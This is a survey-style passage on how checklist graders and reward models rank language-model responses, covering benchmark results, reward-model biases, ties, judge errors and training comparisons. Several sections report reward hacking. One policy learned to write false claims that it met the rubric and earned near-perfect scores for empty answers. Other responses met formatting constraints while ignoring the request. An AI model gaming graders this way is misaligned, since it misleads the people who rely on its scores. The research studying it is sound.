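The checklist method in *Support Vector Rubrics* comes much closer to the best reward models, partly because it learns from the same kind of data. It uses one bank of 1,024 items instead of a new checklist for every prompt. To build the bank, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, processes preference pairs from the public dataset HelpSteer3 and generates candidate items that the preferred response satisfies better than the rejected one. A small network learns which items suit which prompts, and training gives each item a weight, using a loss of the same form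 as Bradley-Terry.

Training then concentrates on the pairs that the bank still ranks incorrectly, or ranks correctly by only a small margin. For each pair, a language model also writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and the method adds items to the bank that distinguish the two. To grade a pair, the method picks six items for the prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B compares the responses on each.

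The next table compares this learned bank with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2). The last two columns show results for GPT-OSS-120B with checklists it wrote itself and with no checklist.

| Test | Skywork-V2 | Learned bank | Self-written checklist | No checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 99.4% | 95.5% | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 90.4% | 87.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
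| RewardBench Reasoning | 99.6% | 98.4% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
| RewardBench Safety | 95.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 84.5% | 80.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise instructions | 64.1% | 81.9% | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 77.6% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | 96.7% | 72.4% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 98.4% | 87.5% | 80.4% | 89.3% |
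| RM-Bench (mean of three levels) | 92.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% | 88.9% |
| **Average of all 12 scores** | **90.3%** | **87.2%** | **78.5%** | **87.0%** |

Skywork-V2's overall lead of 3.1 points comes almost entirely from the two safety tests. Without them, it averages 89.2% and the learned bank averages 89.1%. The bank's win on precise instructions, 81.9% to 64.1%, nearly makes up for its smaller losses on other non-safety tests.

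The learned bank's lead over Skywork-V2 may be smaller than it looks, because the two scores may come from different tests. *RewardBench 2* normally asks a grader to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. *Support Vector Rubrics* describes its figures as pairwise accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. But Skywork-V2's 64.1% is close to the 66.2% that its developers reported, so it may come from the four-way test. A reward model that scores 64.1% on that test gets between 64% and 88% of the individual pairs right. The learned bank's 81.9% is inside that range, so if the bank's figure is pairwise accuracy, these numbers don't show which grader is better.

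The safety gap probably comes more from training data than from checklists themselves. HelpSteer3 has few pairs about refusals, and only 33 of the bank's 1,024 items concern safety, while Skywork's developers trained it on preference data collected specifically for safety. GPT-OSS-120B's self-written checklists also scored higher on safety than the learned bank, at 88.1% and 84.4%, so a strong model can write checklists that allow for a refusal, at least on these benchmarks.

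### RubricBench

Most pairs in general benchmarks are fairly easy for a good grader. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, set out to collect hard ones. They took pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, and kept 1,147 that met at least one of three conditions:

- The prompt makes several demands, which may be unstated. A request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, for example, implies avoiding jargon.
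- The rejected response looks better than the preferred one because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models made at least two distinct kinds of error when they reasoned about the pair.

Annotators then wrote a checklist of two to ten yes/no items for each prompt without seeing the responses. This lets us compare how accurate a judge model is when it uses a human-written checklist, a generated one or none.

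The three conventional reward models in the study scored between 47.1% and 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Judge models with generated checklists mostly scored between 45% and 58%, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 60.4%. With human-written checklists, the strongest judges reached about 85%.

The reward models could still be useful on ordinary prompts despite these scores. Suppose a reward model gives credit for both content and appearance. In 700 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, the better response also looks better, and the model gets 90% of these right. In the other 300, the worse response looks better, and the model gets 50% right. Its accuracy over all the pairs is 78%, but it would score only 50% on a benchmark made up of those 300. Athene-RM-8B's near-chance score on the hard part of RM-Bench has a similar explanation.

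Preferring the longer response is often a reasonable guess, but it is always wrong on pairs that a filter picked because the longer response lost. A checklist avoids this error if its items don't mention length. Scores varied widely among judges without a checklist. Gemini 3 Pro reached 57.3%, above all three reward models, but DeepSeek-v3.2 scored only 38.8%, well below chance. RubricBench is therefore useful for testing whether superficial features mislead a grader, but it is a poor guide to the grader's average accuracy.

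The reward models in that comparison were also fairly old. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports results for Skywork-V2 on the same pairs. In the next table, GPT-OSS-120B is the judge for all three kinds of checklist.

| RubricBench prompts | Skywork-V2 | Self-written checklist | Learned bank | Human-written checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.0% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Instruction following | 69.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
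| Science and maths | 58.0% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Code | 52.0% | 59.0% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 48.8% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| **Overall** | **61.0%** | **59.0%** | **82.8%** | **83.1%** |

Skywork-V2 and the self-written checklists are about equally accurate overall, but the reward model is better on chat and safety, while the checklists are better on science, maths and code. They tie on instruction following, where we might expect checklists to do best. The human-written checklists and the learned bank both beat Skywork-V2 by 16 points on these prompts, which supports the idea that a good checklist helps with precise instructions, this time on a benchmark of pairs. The safety figures come from only about 80 pairs, but the 29-point gap on safety is too large to be due to chance.

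The learned bank's near-tie with the human-written checklists is impressive but calls for some caution, because HelpSteer3 supplied both the bank's training data and some of RubricBench's pairs. The team removed training examples that shared text with the benchmark, but the bank could still have learned the habits of the people who labelled both. The bank's accuracy also depends heavily on its weights. It fell from 82.8% to 64.3% when the team kept the selected items but weighted them equally.

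### The gap between human-written and generated checklists

A generated checklist could fail because its items are poor or because the judge grades them badly. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by having both people and Gemini judge 100 randomly chosen pairs with each kind of checklist.

| Who judged | Human-written checklist | Gemini's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
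| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the checklist made a difference of about 30 points, compared with 7 to 9 for changing the judge. Even careful people did poorly when they had to follow the generated checklist items, so most of the problem is in the items.

One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human-written checklist requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The generated one checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. Another prompt requests explicit content about a real celebrity. The human-written checklist requires a refusal, while the generated one checks whether the response included all the requested details. Such reversals explain why judges with generated checklists scored only 25% to 39% on the safety pairs in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, while human-written checklists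 raised their scores to about 90%.

Across five methods, generated checklists also recovered only 26% to 54% of the items that people wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call these items "hallucinated", which is too strong, because their matching rule was strict and an item can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. But people who used generated checklists got only 61% of pairs right, so the extra items can't have made up for the missing ones.

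Generating more rubrics doesn't seem to help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of rubrics sampled from it rose from 4 to 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human items and 85.3% with eight.

Judges sometimes fail to apply a checklist even when humans wrote it. In one coding example, an item required a complete replacement function. The judge noted that one response didn't provide one, then chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better.

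### When a checklist makes a judge worse

On RubricBench, judges usually did better even with a generated checklist than with none. On more ordinary pairs, generated checklists can make judges less accurate. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on the three general benchmarks without a checklist and 78.5% with its own checklists, which lowered its score on 10 of the 12 tests. The exceptions were precise instructions and the safety part of RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar loss for a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, which fell from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2 when it followed its own checklists.

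These results are consistent with each other if a checklist mainly replaces the judge's overall impression. That helps when the impression is misleading, as RubricBench's filter makes likely, and hurts when the impression is good and the items are generic. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found no consistent gain from generated checklists either. It attributes this to models falling back on broad criteria such as clarity and completeness, whereas lawyers' questions depend on specific legal issues.

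Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, ran a broader test in which GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, for instance with fewer items, more items or a round of self-correction. Eight judge models then used the checklists to pick the better response in pairs from LLMBar, a dataset that includes responses designed to fool judges, and to rate single responses from InFoBench on a scale from 1 to 5.

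The researchers also tried using checklists selectively. Each judge first evaluated everything ten times without a checklist, then used one only where its verdicts had varied. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method tested on LLMBar, and in none of the 48 tested on InFoBench.

On LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. On InFoBench, every judge did best with one checklist method and worst with another, and no method was consistently best. Disagreement between the human raters may partly explain this. The reported correlation between InFoBench's expert raters was only 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones, so no grader could have matched their ratings very closely.

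### Removing one item at a time

To find out which items cause trouble, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one by one and had the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, grade the responses again. They measured the effect of each removal as:

> change = |human score − score with all items| − |human score − score without the item|

Suppose people give a response 4.0 on average, while the judge gives it 3.2 with the full checklist and 3.7 without one item. Removing the item narrows the gap between the judge's score and the human score from 0.8 to 0.3, a change of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the item counts as negative in the study. An item is positive if removing it widens the gap.

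They ran this test only on checklists that had clearly helped or clearly hurt.

| Dataset | Positive items in helpful checklists | Negative items in harmful checklists |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 1,079 of 2,018 (53.5%) | 3,847 of 9,157 (42.0%) |
| InFoBench | 56 of 56 (100%) | 599 of 1,472 (40.7%) |

The 40% figure for harmful checklists is an unreliable estimate of how many items are bad, because it includes any change above zero, however small. The judge's scores also vary from one attempt to the next, so an item with no real effect would be counted as negative up to half of the time. Most of the changes were small.

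Furuhashi and colleagues read about 200 negative items whose removal had moved the judge's score substantially closer to the human one. They judged 87% of these items reasonable for the prompt and about 10% too narrow. Of the reasonable items, 77% overlapped with criteria people had written for the same prompts.

So a model generated much the same criterion that people had written, yet using it moved the judge's scores away from people's ratings. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the ratings are inconsistent and that raters don't always apply the criteria they would endorse. That is plausible given how much the InFoBench raters disagreed. But the judge, which had seven billion parameters, may also have graded valid items badly or given a minor item too much weight in its final score. Repeating the test with a stronger judge would help distinguish between these explanations.

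### What the human label measures

A valid item can also lower agreement with people for a simpler reason. An overall rating and a list of requirements measure different things, as the two meeting emails showed, so when the two labels differ, a grader that matches one cannot match the other.

Benchmarks mix these questions together, and some of their labels don't come from human preferences. The Chatbot Arena votes in PPE record which response a user liked better. In *RewardBench 2*, a program checks which response followed a precise instruction, a factuality label requires two language models to agree, and GPT-4o labels the safety responses using written rubrics. A checklist has an advantage when the label comes from a program that tests one stated requirement, while a reward model has the advantage when the label is a vote, because it is trained to predict votes.

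In the safety results, however, reward models do best on labels that come from written rubrics. Those rubrics include criteria for when a response should refuse, which generated checklists often leave out. A checklist score closely measures compliance only if the checklist contains the right requirements, including those the user didn't state.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, provide a rough measure of how often the two targets conflict. They had a strong language model write checklists from the prompts alone and grade each response separately, without seeing the preference label. Across 41,388 pairs from five preference datasets, the preferred response scored higher on the checklist 73% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. The responses tied in 5% of pairs, and the rest produced invalid output. Some of the reversals must be grading errors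 or bad labels, so 20% probably overestimates how often people prefer the less compliant response.

Some preferences may be impossible to capture in a checklist. The learned bank and the human-written checklists both failed on 42 RubricBench pairs, and *Support Vector Rubrics* attributes 18 of these to taste, with no criterion that anyone could check. The two also got different pairs wrong, despite their nearly equal accuracy. The human-written checklists judged 10 more code pairs and 6 more safety pairs correctly, while the learned bank judged 7 more correctly among pairs labelled by general human preference. These differences are small but in the expected direction, because the bank learned its items and weights from preferences.

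Liu and Wang saw the same trade-off within a single system. They trained a small model to write checklists, then trained it further by rewarding checklists that favoured the preferred response. The new checklists predicted people's preferences more accurately but matched expert-written checklists less closely.

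## Why the two rank the same responses differently

A checklist and a reward model can agree barely more often than chance when all the responses are decent samples from one policy. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on several kinds of task and scored its answers to writing prompts with both graders. Among responses that received at least half of the checklist credit, they took the pairs that the checklist scored differently and calculated the share that the reward model ordered the same way minus the share it ordered the opposite way. Averaged over all of training, this difference was only a few hundredths above zero. A difference of 0.04, for example, would mean 52% agreement if the reward model never tied.

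Some of the disagreement is noise, since even two halves of the same checklist agree poorly on samples like these. Leaving out the weak responses also narrows the range of quality, which lowers agreement. Other causes systematically favour particular kinds of response, so averaging over more prompts won't remove them.

### What reward models pick up from preferences

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases. Two of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, were also in the comparison with the 329-item checklist. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so a preference for the wrong answer was clearly a mistake.

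| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Against hedging | Start the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Towards agreeing with the user | The user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right | The reward model sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time |
| Towards certain answer positions | Move the correct answer around in a list of options | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions |
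| Towards some models' writing styles | Correlate the reward with how typical a text is of a particular language model | About 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

Any of these can reverse a ranking. For instance, a medical checklist may well include an item on admitting uncertainty. A correct answer that hedges would then earn checklist credit for the same sentence that lowers its reward model score.

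The effect of length has reversed in some newer reward models. The researchers took correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had a language model pad the correct ones to an average of 477. The DeBERTa model performed at chance on the originals but usually chose the correct solution once it was padded, so it was rewarding length rather than correct maths. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often after padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

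We therefore can't assume that a reward model scores longer responses higher. Athene-RM-8B's results on RM-Bench suggest that it still does, but a newer model might need its own test. The effect on ordinary samples may also be small. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, the absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged 0.10 across the five models, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward. Length should matter more when two responses differ greatly in length, as the two meeting emails do.

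Checklist judges often have instructions to ignore length and style. They may not follow these instructions perfectly, but a change of style will still probably affect the reward model's score more than the checklist score.

It is possible to remove some biases from a reward model without retraining it. For hedging, Fein and colleagues averaged the final hidden states of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. If p is this direction and h is a response's hidden state, the corrected state is:

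> h_new = h − (p · h) p

The final layer then computes a score from the corrected state as usual. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. A similar correction for length lowered that accuracy slightly, to 69.3%. The method did not work for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

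### A bias planted in the labels

Those tests show that reward models have biases, but not how they arise. Gaebler and colleagues traced one bias from the preference labels to the behaviour of a trained model.

In their experiment, a language model recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, according to US employment statistics. Only the person's name and pronouns varied. When a label favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, the team flipped the label with probability q. They repeated the experiment at increasing values of q.

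They then fitted both ordinary reward models and checklist weights to the altered labels. They used each reward to pick responses for fine-tuning and measured how often the fine-tuned model made the stereotyped recommendation. A model unaffected by names would make it 50% of the time.

As q increased, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially with reward models but changed little with checklist rewards. With reward models, the bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The main results are for GPT-OSS 20B, but Gemma and Qwen behaved similarly.

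Suppose the original labels are evenly split and q is 0.4. The flips raise the share favouring the stereotype from 50% to 70%. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these labels will score the stereotyped response higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It can learn this difference because its hidden state can represent both the person's apparent gender and the recommended job.

The checklist reward uses much less information, because its only inputs are the item grades. One item grades whether a response treats comparable people differently, but no item records which group benefits. A weight on that item can penalise unequal treatment, but it can't specifically favour responses that suggest nursing to women and engineering to men. The flipped labels therefore act mostly as noise when the weights are fitted.

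Some bias could still get through if another item correlated with the stereotype. For example, if the language model wrote more confidently when its recommendation fitted the stereotype, a weight on confidence would bring some of the bias into the score. Forcing the weights to have sensible signs made little difference in this experiment, which suggests that the result depended mostly on the choice of items.

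The checklist also protects only against biases that its items can't express. The same checklist had an item for sycophancy, so fitting the weights to Gemma's rankings could produce a reward for sycophancy, although anyone reading the weights could then see the bias and correct it. The gender experiment is a favourable case because it tested a bias that the items could barely express.

### Qualities that no item mentions

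The checklist also gives no credit for good qualities that its items leave out, such as warmth in the meeting emails. Gaebler and colleagues tried to avoid such gaps by writing items on accuracy, clarity and many other behaviours that their experiments didn't target. They warn that developers can't control a behaviour that the items omit. A checklist with five or ten items will usually omit far more than theirs.

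Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence of which qualities checklists miss. Three judge models, working without checklists, rated responses written before and after training on a checklist reward. They rated the later responses higher on completeness but lower on every other quality, including overall quality. This makes sense if many checklist items test whether a response contains something. Adding material can satisfy such items, while an extra error or a rambling paragraph doesn't lower the score unless another item penalises it.

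We can't infer from this that a reward model would have preferred the earlier responses. The judges had no rubric, and a reward model that scores longer responses higher might have ranked the responses as the checklist did.

The gap is widest when the checklist covers only constraints that a program can verify. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes responses that satisfy the stated constraints yet fail to answer the request. For example, if a checklist asks for three lower-case bullet points, a response in that format would pass every formatting item even if it were about the wrong subject.

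### Exact requirements

A checklist score can jump when a response changes by a single word. If the meeting email must be under 80 words, a 79-word draft can score 1.00 on the four-item checklist, but the same draft with one more word scores 0.75. A reward model has no such cutoff built into its design. Its hidden states for the two drafts are probably almost identical, and so are its scores.

Liu and Wang's grading instructions include a response about photosynthesis in which each bullet point may have at most six words. One bullet, "chlorophyll converts light into chemical energy", has exactly six. Adding "then" would break the rule without making the bullet read any worse. A program can count the words, but a reward model has to detect the violation in a single pass over the text, without writing out a count.

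Preference training may do little to teach a reward model to check exact limits, such as a word count. Most prompts have no exact limit, and a labeller who doesn't count the words may prefer the response that breaks the rule. The loss then trains the reward model to overlook the violation too. This is a plausible explanation for Athene-RM-8B's 57% accuracy on IFEval, but that figure doesn't distinguish between failing to detect a violation and giving it too little weight. A better test would break one requirement in an otherwise unchanged response, then compare the drop in reward with the effect of a small change in tone.

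The checklist's strictness isn't always right either. Someone who asks for an email under 80 words would rarely mind 82, so a reward model that lowers the score only slightly may be closer to what the user wants. But if the text has to fit into a form that cuts off anything longer, a response over the limit should fail, as it does under the checklist.

### Ties

Sometimes the two graders differ because the checklist gives every response the same score. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model that wrote both responses and checklists, and tested it on 100 fixed prompts at five points during training. On 27% to 44% of the prompts, every response in the group received the same reward. These ties occurred even though the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, which might produce fewer ties than adding up yes/no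 items.

Ties are common because many checklist items give every response the same result. In *RuACT* (2026), a study of training on medical prompts, 35.7% of the items were passed by every response in a group, and another 25.2% were failed by every response. The remaining 39% affected the ranking, so a ten-item checklist in effect ranked responses with about four items.

A lenient judge creates more ties. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first graded research reports by marking each item as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. About half of the scores were close to full marks. The team suspected that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with, so they began showing it a reference report as well.

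A reward model will nearly always give different scores to responses that tie on a checklist, and those differences may reflect real differences in quality. In *RuACT*, an independent judge scored responses from 0 to 1 on items that all of them had passed. It found some difference in quality on 71% of these items, compared with 29% of the items that all the responses had failed. The 71% counts differences of any size, so part of it may be due to inconsistency in the judge. Still, responses that pass the same item often seem to differ in quality.

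Breaking a tie doesn't guarantee a better ranking, though. *RuACT* took the checklist items that every response passed and split them into finer ones, and agreement between the reward and an independent judge of quality rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. A control with shuffled finer items distinguished about as many responses, but agreement fell to 53.6%. When two responses both get full marks on a checklist, a reward model may score the better one higher, or it may favour the one with the more familiar style.

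Some ties are correct, because nearly identical responses should get the same score, even if there are eight of them. Chen and colleagues separate correct ties from incorrect ones by measuring how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. If the responses differ a lot and still tie, the checklist is more likely to be the problem.

### Items graded wrongly

A checklist with suitable items can still rank responses badly if the judge marks the items incorrectly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One item required the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only said that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marked the item as met.

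A test of how often this happens used 1,000 responses that a judge had credited for a checklist item. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each response, one with the content the item required removed and the other with some generic statements irrelevant to the item removed.

| Judge | Passes that survived deleting the required content | Passes that survived deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
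| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The first column should be close to zero. Deleting the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting irrelevant text did. The difference was 25 points for the newer judge, but it still passed most of the responses that no longer met the requirement. These responses came from a policy in training, and both judges were small models, so the pass rates could be lower for ordinary responses and stronger judges.

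A response can also earn credit by claiming to comply. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare two responses to a physics problem that asks for a derivation. One included claims that it gave the full derivation, was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria. It scored a perfect 1.000. The other set out actual equations and scored 0.648.

The model that produced the empty response had learned this habit during training, and a keyword search flagged similar claims in 75.2% of its responses. The researchers regraded the flagged responses with the same judge and items, but told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Much of the first model's original score therefore depended on the judge not having this instruction.

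A reward model might also have given the empty response a high score. Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer confident wording, and a statement that every requirement has been met sounds very confident. If both graders score the response highly, the error won't show up as a disagreement.

Other errors are smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues describe judges that accept half of a two-part requirement, fewer examples than the item requires, or a related idea in place of the required one. In the meeting example, a careless judge might count "I'm happy to fit around your morning" as a second date, which would raise the warm email's score from 0.50 to 0.75.

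### When checklist judges disagree with each other

Disagreement between two judges using the same checklist is an easy-to-measure warning of grading problems. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had pairs of judges rate each response during training on medical and science prompts, and excluded a response from the training update when its ratings were too far apart.

On medical prompts, a model trained on the averaged ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. This fell between the scores from training with each judge alone, 0.296 and 0.338. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The disputed ratings were apparently misleading enough to lower the score, even when averaged.

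The exact threshold mattered more than this explanation would predict. On a smaller test set, the score was 0.314 with no exclusions, 0.273 with 2% excluded, 0.330 with 5%, and 0.251 with 14%. It is hard to see why removing the worst 2% would lower the score so much. Differences between training runs may account for some of these results, including some of the improvement.

Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge produced better models for some kinds of medical conversation, such as emergencies, and training with GPT-4o-mini did so for others, so neither was simply the noisier judge. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding disputed responses could discard cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem. Their judges also gave overall ratings after reading the checklist, so two judges could agree on every item and still disagree about how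 much each one matters.

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), adding an item on appropriateness reduced the responses' coverage by 1.8 points according to one judge's grades. A second judge's grades for the same responses showed no loss.

### How to diagnose a disagreement

The causes need different fixes, so it helps to find out which one is responsible. A developer can start by scoring pairs of responses to the same prompt with both graders, then sorting the pairs by whether the graders agree on the order, disagree, or the checklist gives a tie. Without seeing the scores, people then label a random sample from each group, including the one where the graders agree, because both graders can be wrong.

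Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs of drafts of the meeting email, with 100 labels from each group:

| Group | Pairs | People chose the checklist's favourite | People chose the reward model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 600 | 88% | 88% |
| Opposite order | 250 | 55% | 45% |
| Checklist tie | 150 | No favourite | 70% |

The sample overrepresents disagreements, so the developer has to weight each result by the size of its group. The reward model matches people on about 746 pairs (528 + 113 + 105). The checklist matches them on about 666, or 741 if each tie counts as half a match. With ties counted this way, their accuracies are almost equal, at 75% and 74%, but their errors fall on different pairs. The 55% is too close to an even split to show which is better, since 100 labels leave a margin of error of about 10 points.

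It helps to ask people separately which response follows the instructions better. If they choose the response the checklist scores higher 85% of the time on that question, but only 55% of the time when asked which is better overall, many of the opposite rankings reflect different definitions of quality rather than grading errors.

The developer can then test specific explanations:

- **Length:** Check how often the reward model's favourite is the longer response. If this is 75% for opposite rankings and 52% for matching ones, length is a suspect, although something that comes with length could be responsible. Rewriting both responses to the same length and scoring them again is a stronger test. With access to the reward model's hidden states, Fein and colleagues' correction offers another.
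- **Missing criteria:** Ask the labellers for their reasons and look for any that no item covers. Add an item and test it on new pairs, because an item written to explain one pair will almost always fix that pair.
- **Item errors:** Have people mark the items again and recalculate the checklist score. Responses on which two judges disagree are a good place to start. Fan and Yoon's deletion test also works here, since an item should fail once the content it requires is gone.

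For the original pair of emails, marking the items again changes nothing. The warm email really does apologise and offer only one date, so item errors can't explain the opposite rankings. The other explanations need edited versions. This one cuts the warm email to 29 words, the length of the plain one:

> Hi Dana, thank you for setting this up. I'm sorry, but I can't join Thursday. You've put so much work into the numbers! Would Monday the 9th suit you?

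The rewards for the edited versions are again invented.

| Version | Checklist score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain email | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Warm email | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| Warm email, cut to 29 words | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Warm email, with a second date and no apology | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Plain email, with a line of thanks | 1.00 | 1.9 |

Shortening the warm email removes 0.4 of its 1.2-point lead, so length explains at most a third of the gap. It may explain less, because the cut also removed the considerate offer to read the draft beforehand. Adding a line of thanks to the plain email raises its reward by 0.5 but leaves its checklist score unchanged, which suggests the checklist is missing an item about courtesy. Correcting both of the warm email's mistakes raises its reward by only 0.1, so the reward model gives very little weight to two things the user explicitly asked for. The corrected warm email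 gets full marks on the checklist and the highest reward in the table, so it is probably the one to send.

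## Which score trains the better model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that checklist grading trained a better instruction follower but lost to a reward model on general chat. The RLCF team started each run from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same conversations between real users and chatbots. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, a grader chose the better one, and the team trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. The graders were the checklist pipeline, two reward models (Skywork-27B and ArmoRM), and the pipeline's judge model with nearly the same prompt but no checklist.

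| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork-27B | ArmoRM | Judge without a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
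| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

Only the checklist improved every score. Some of its gains were small, though, and the team warns that IFEval results varied between the models it trained, so a 1.3-point rise there means little. Skywork-27B's IFEval figure looks slightly too low, since its four component scores average 76.4. Skywork-27B won narrowly on Arena-Hard and clearly on AlpacaEval, where it led the checklist by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after adjusting for length.

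The way the benchmarks work partly explains the pattern. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how many stated requirements a response meets, much as a checklist does. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a language model to judge which of two responses is better overall, and this is closer to what a reward model learns to predict.

On FollowBench, the checklist's biggest gain was on content constraints, such as having to consider inflation when answering a question about the Federal Reserve, rather than on word counts or formatting. Training with checklist scores raised the share of these prompts with every constraint met from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork-27B and ArmoRM scores lowered it to 52.8% and 58.4%. The team suggests that training with checklists teaches a model to attend to the whole instruction.

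The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Each run used the 40% of pairs whose responses its grader scored most differently, so the runs differed in their pairs as well as their labels. The checklist scores also came from a 72-billion-parameter judge that graded every item 25 times. But the same judge did worse on every benchmark without a checklist, so its size can't be the whole explanation.

### Online training with a reward model

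In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) got much better chat results from a reward model. Their method, RLMT, has the policy write a plan before each response, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores only the response. They compared the RLCF team's released model with their own models, which also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative Writing v3 |
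|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| Checklist, DPO (RLCF) | 23.6 | 40.2 | 10.4 | 54.3 |
| Fine-tuned on Gemini responses, no planning | 12.6 | 28.6 | 10.0 | 65.4 |
| The same, then reward model with DPO | 21.1 | 31.4 | 11.4 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reward model with GRPO | 37.4 | 41.6 | 16.3 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned with planning, then reward model with GRPO (RLMT) | 46.3 | 50.5 | 20.8 | 75.6 |

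RLMT beat the checklist-trained model by 22.7 points on WildBench, whose scores run from −100 to 100. WildBench's judge uses a checklist for each prompt, so we can't attribute this result to the benchmark resembling a reward model.

However, the reward source was only one of several differences. Bhaskar and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accounts for most of the model's gain in creative writing. They then used GRPO, which scores new responses from the policy throughout training, whereas the RLCF team collected all its pairs beforehand. Planning also added 8.9 points on both WildBench and AlpacaEval 2.

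The reward-model run closest to RLCF used DPO and no planning. It scored below the checklist-trained model on WildBench (21.1 against 23.6) and AlpacaEval 2 (31.4 against 40.2). This comparison doesn't clearly favor checklists, because fine-tuning on Gemini's responses had lowered both scores before training with the reward model began. From that lower start, reward-model training added 8.5 points on WildBench and 2.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while checklist training added 1.4 and 3.1 to the original model's scores.

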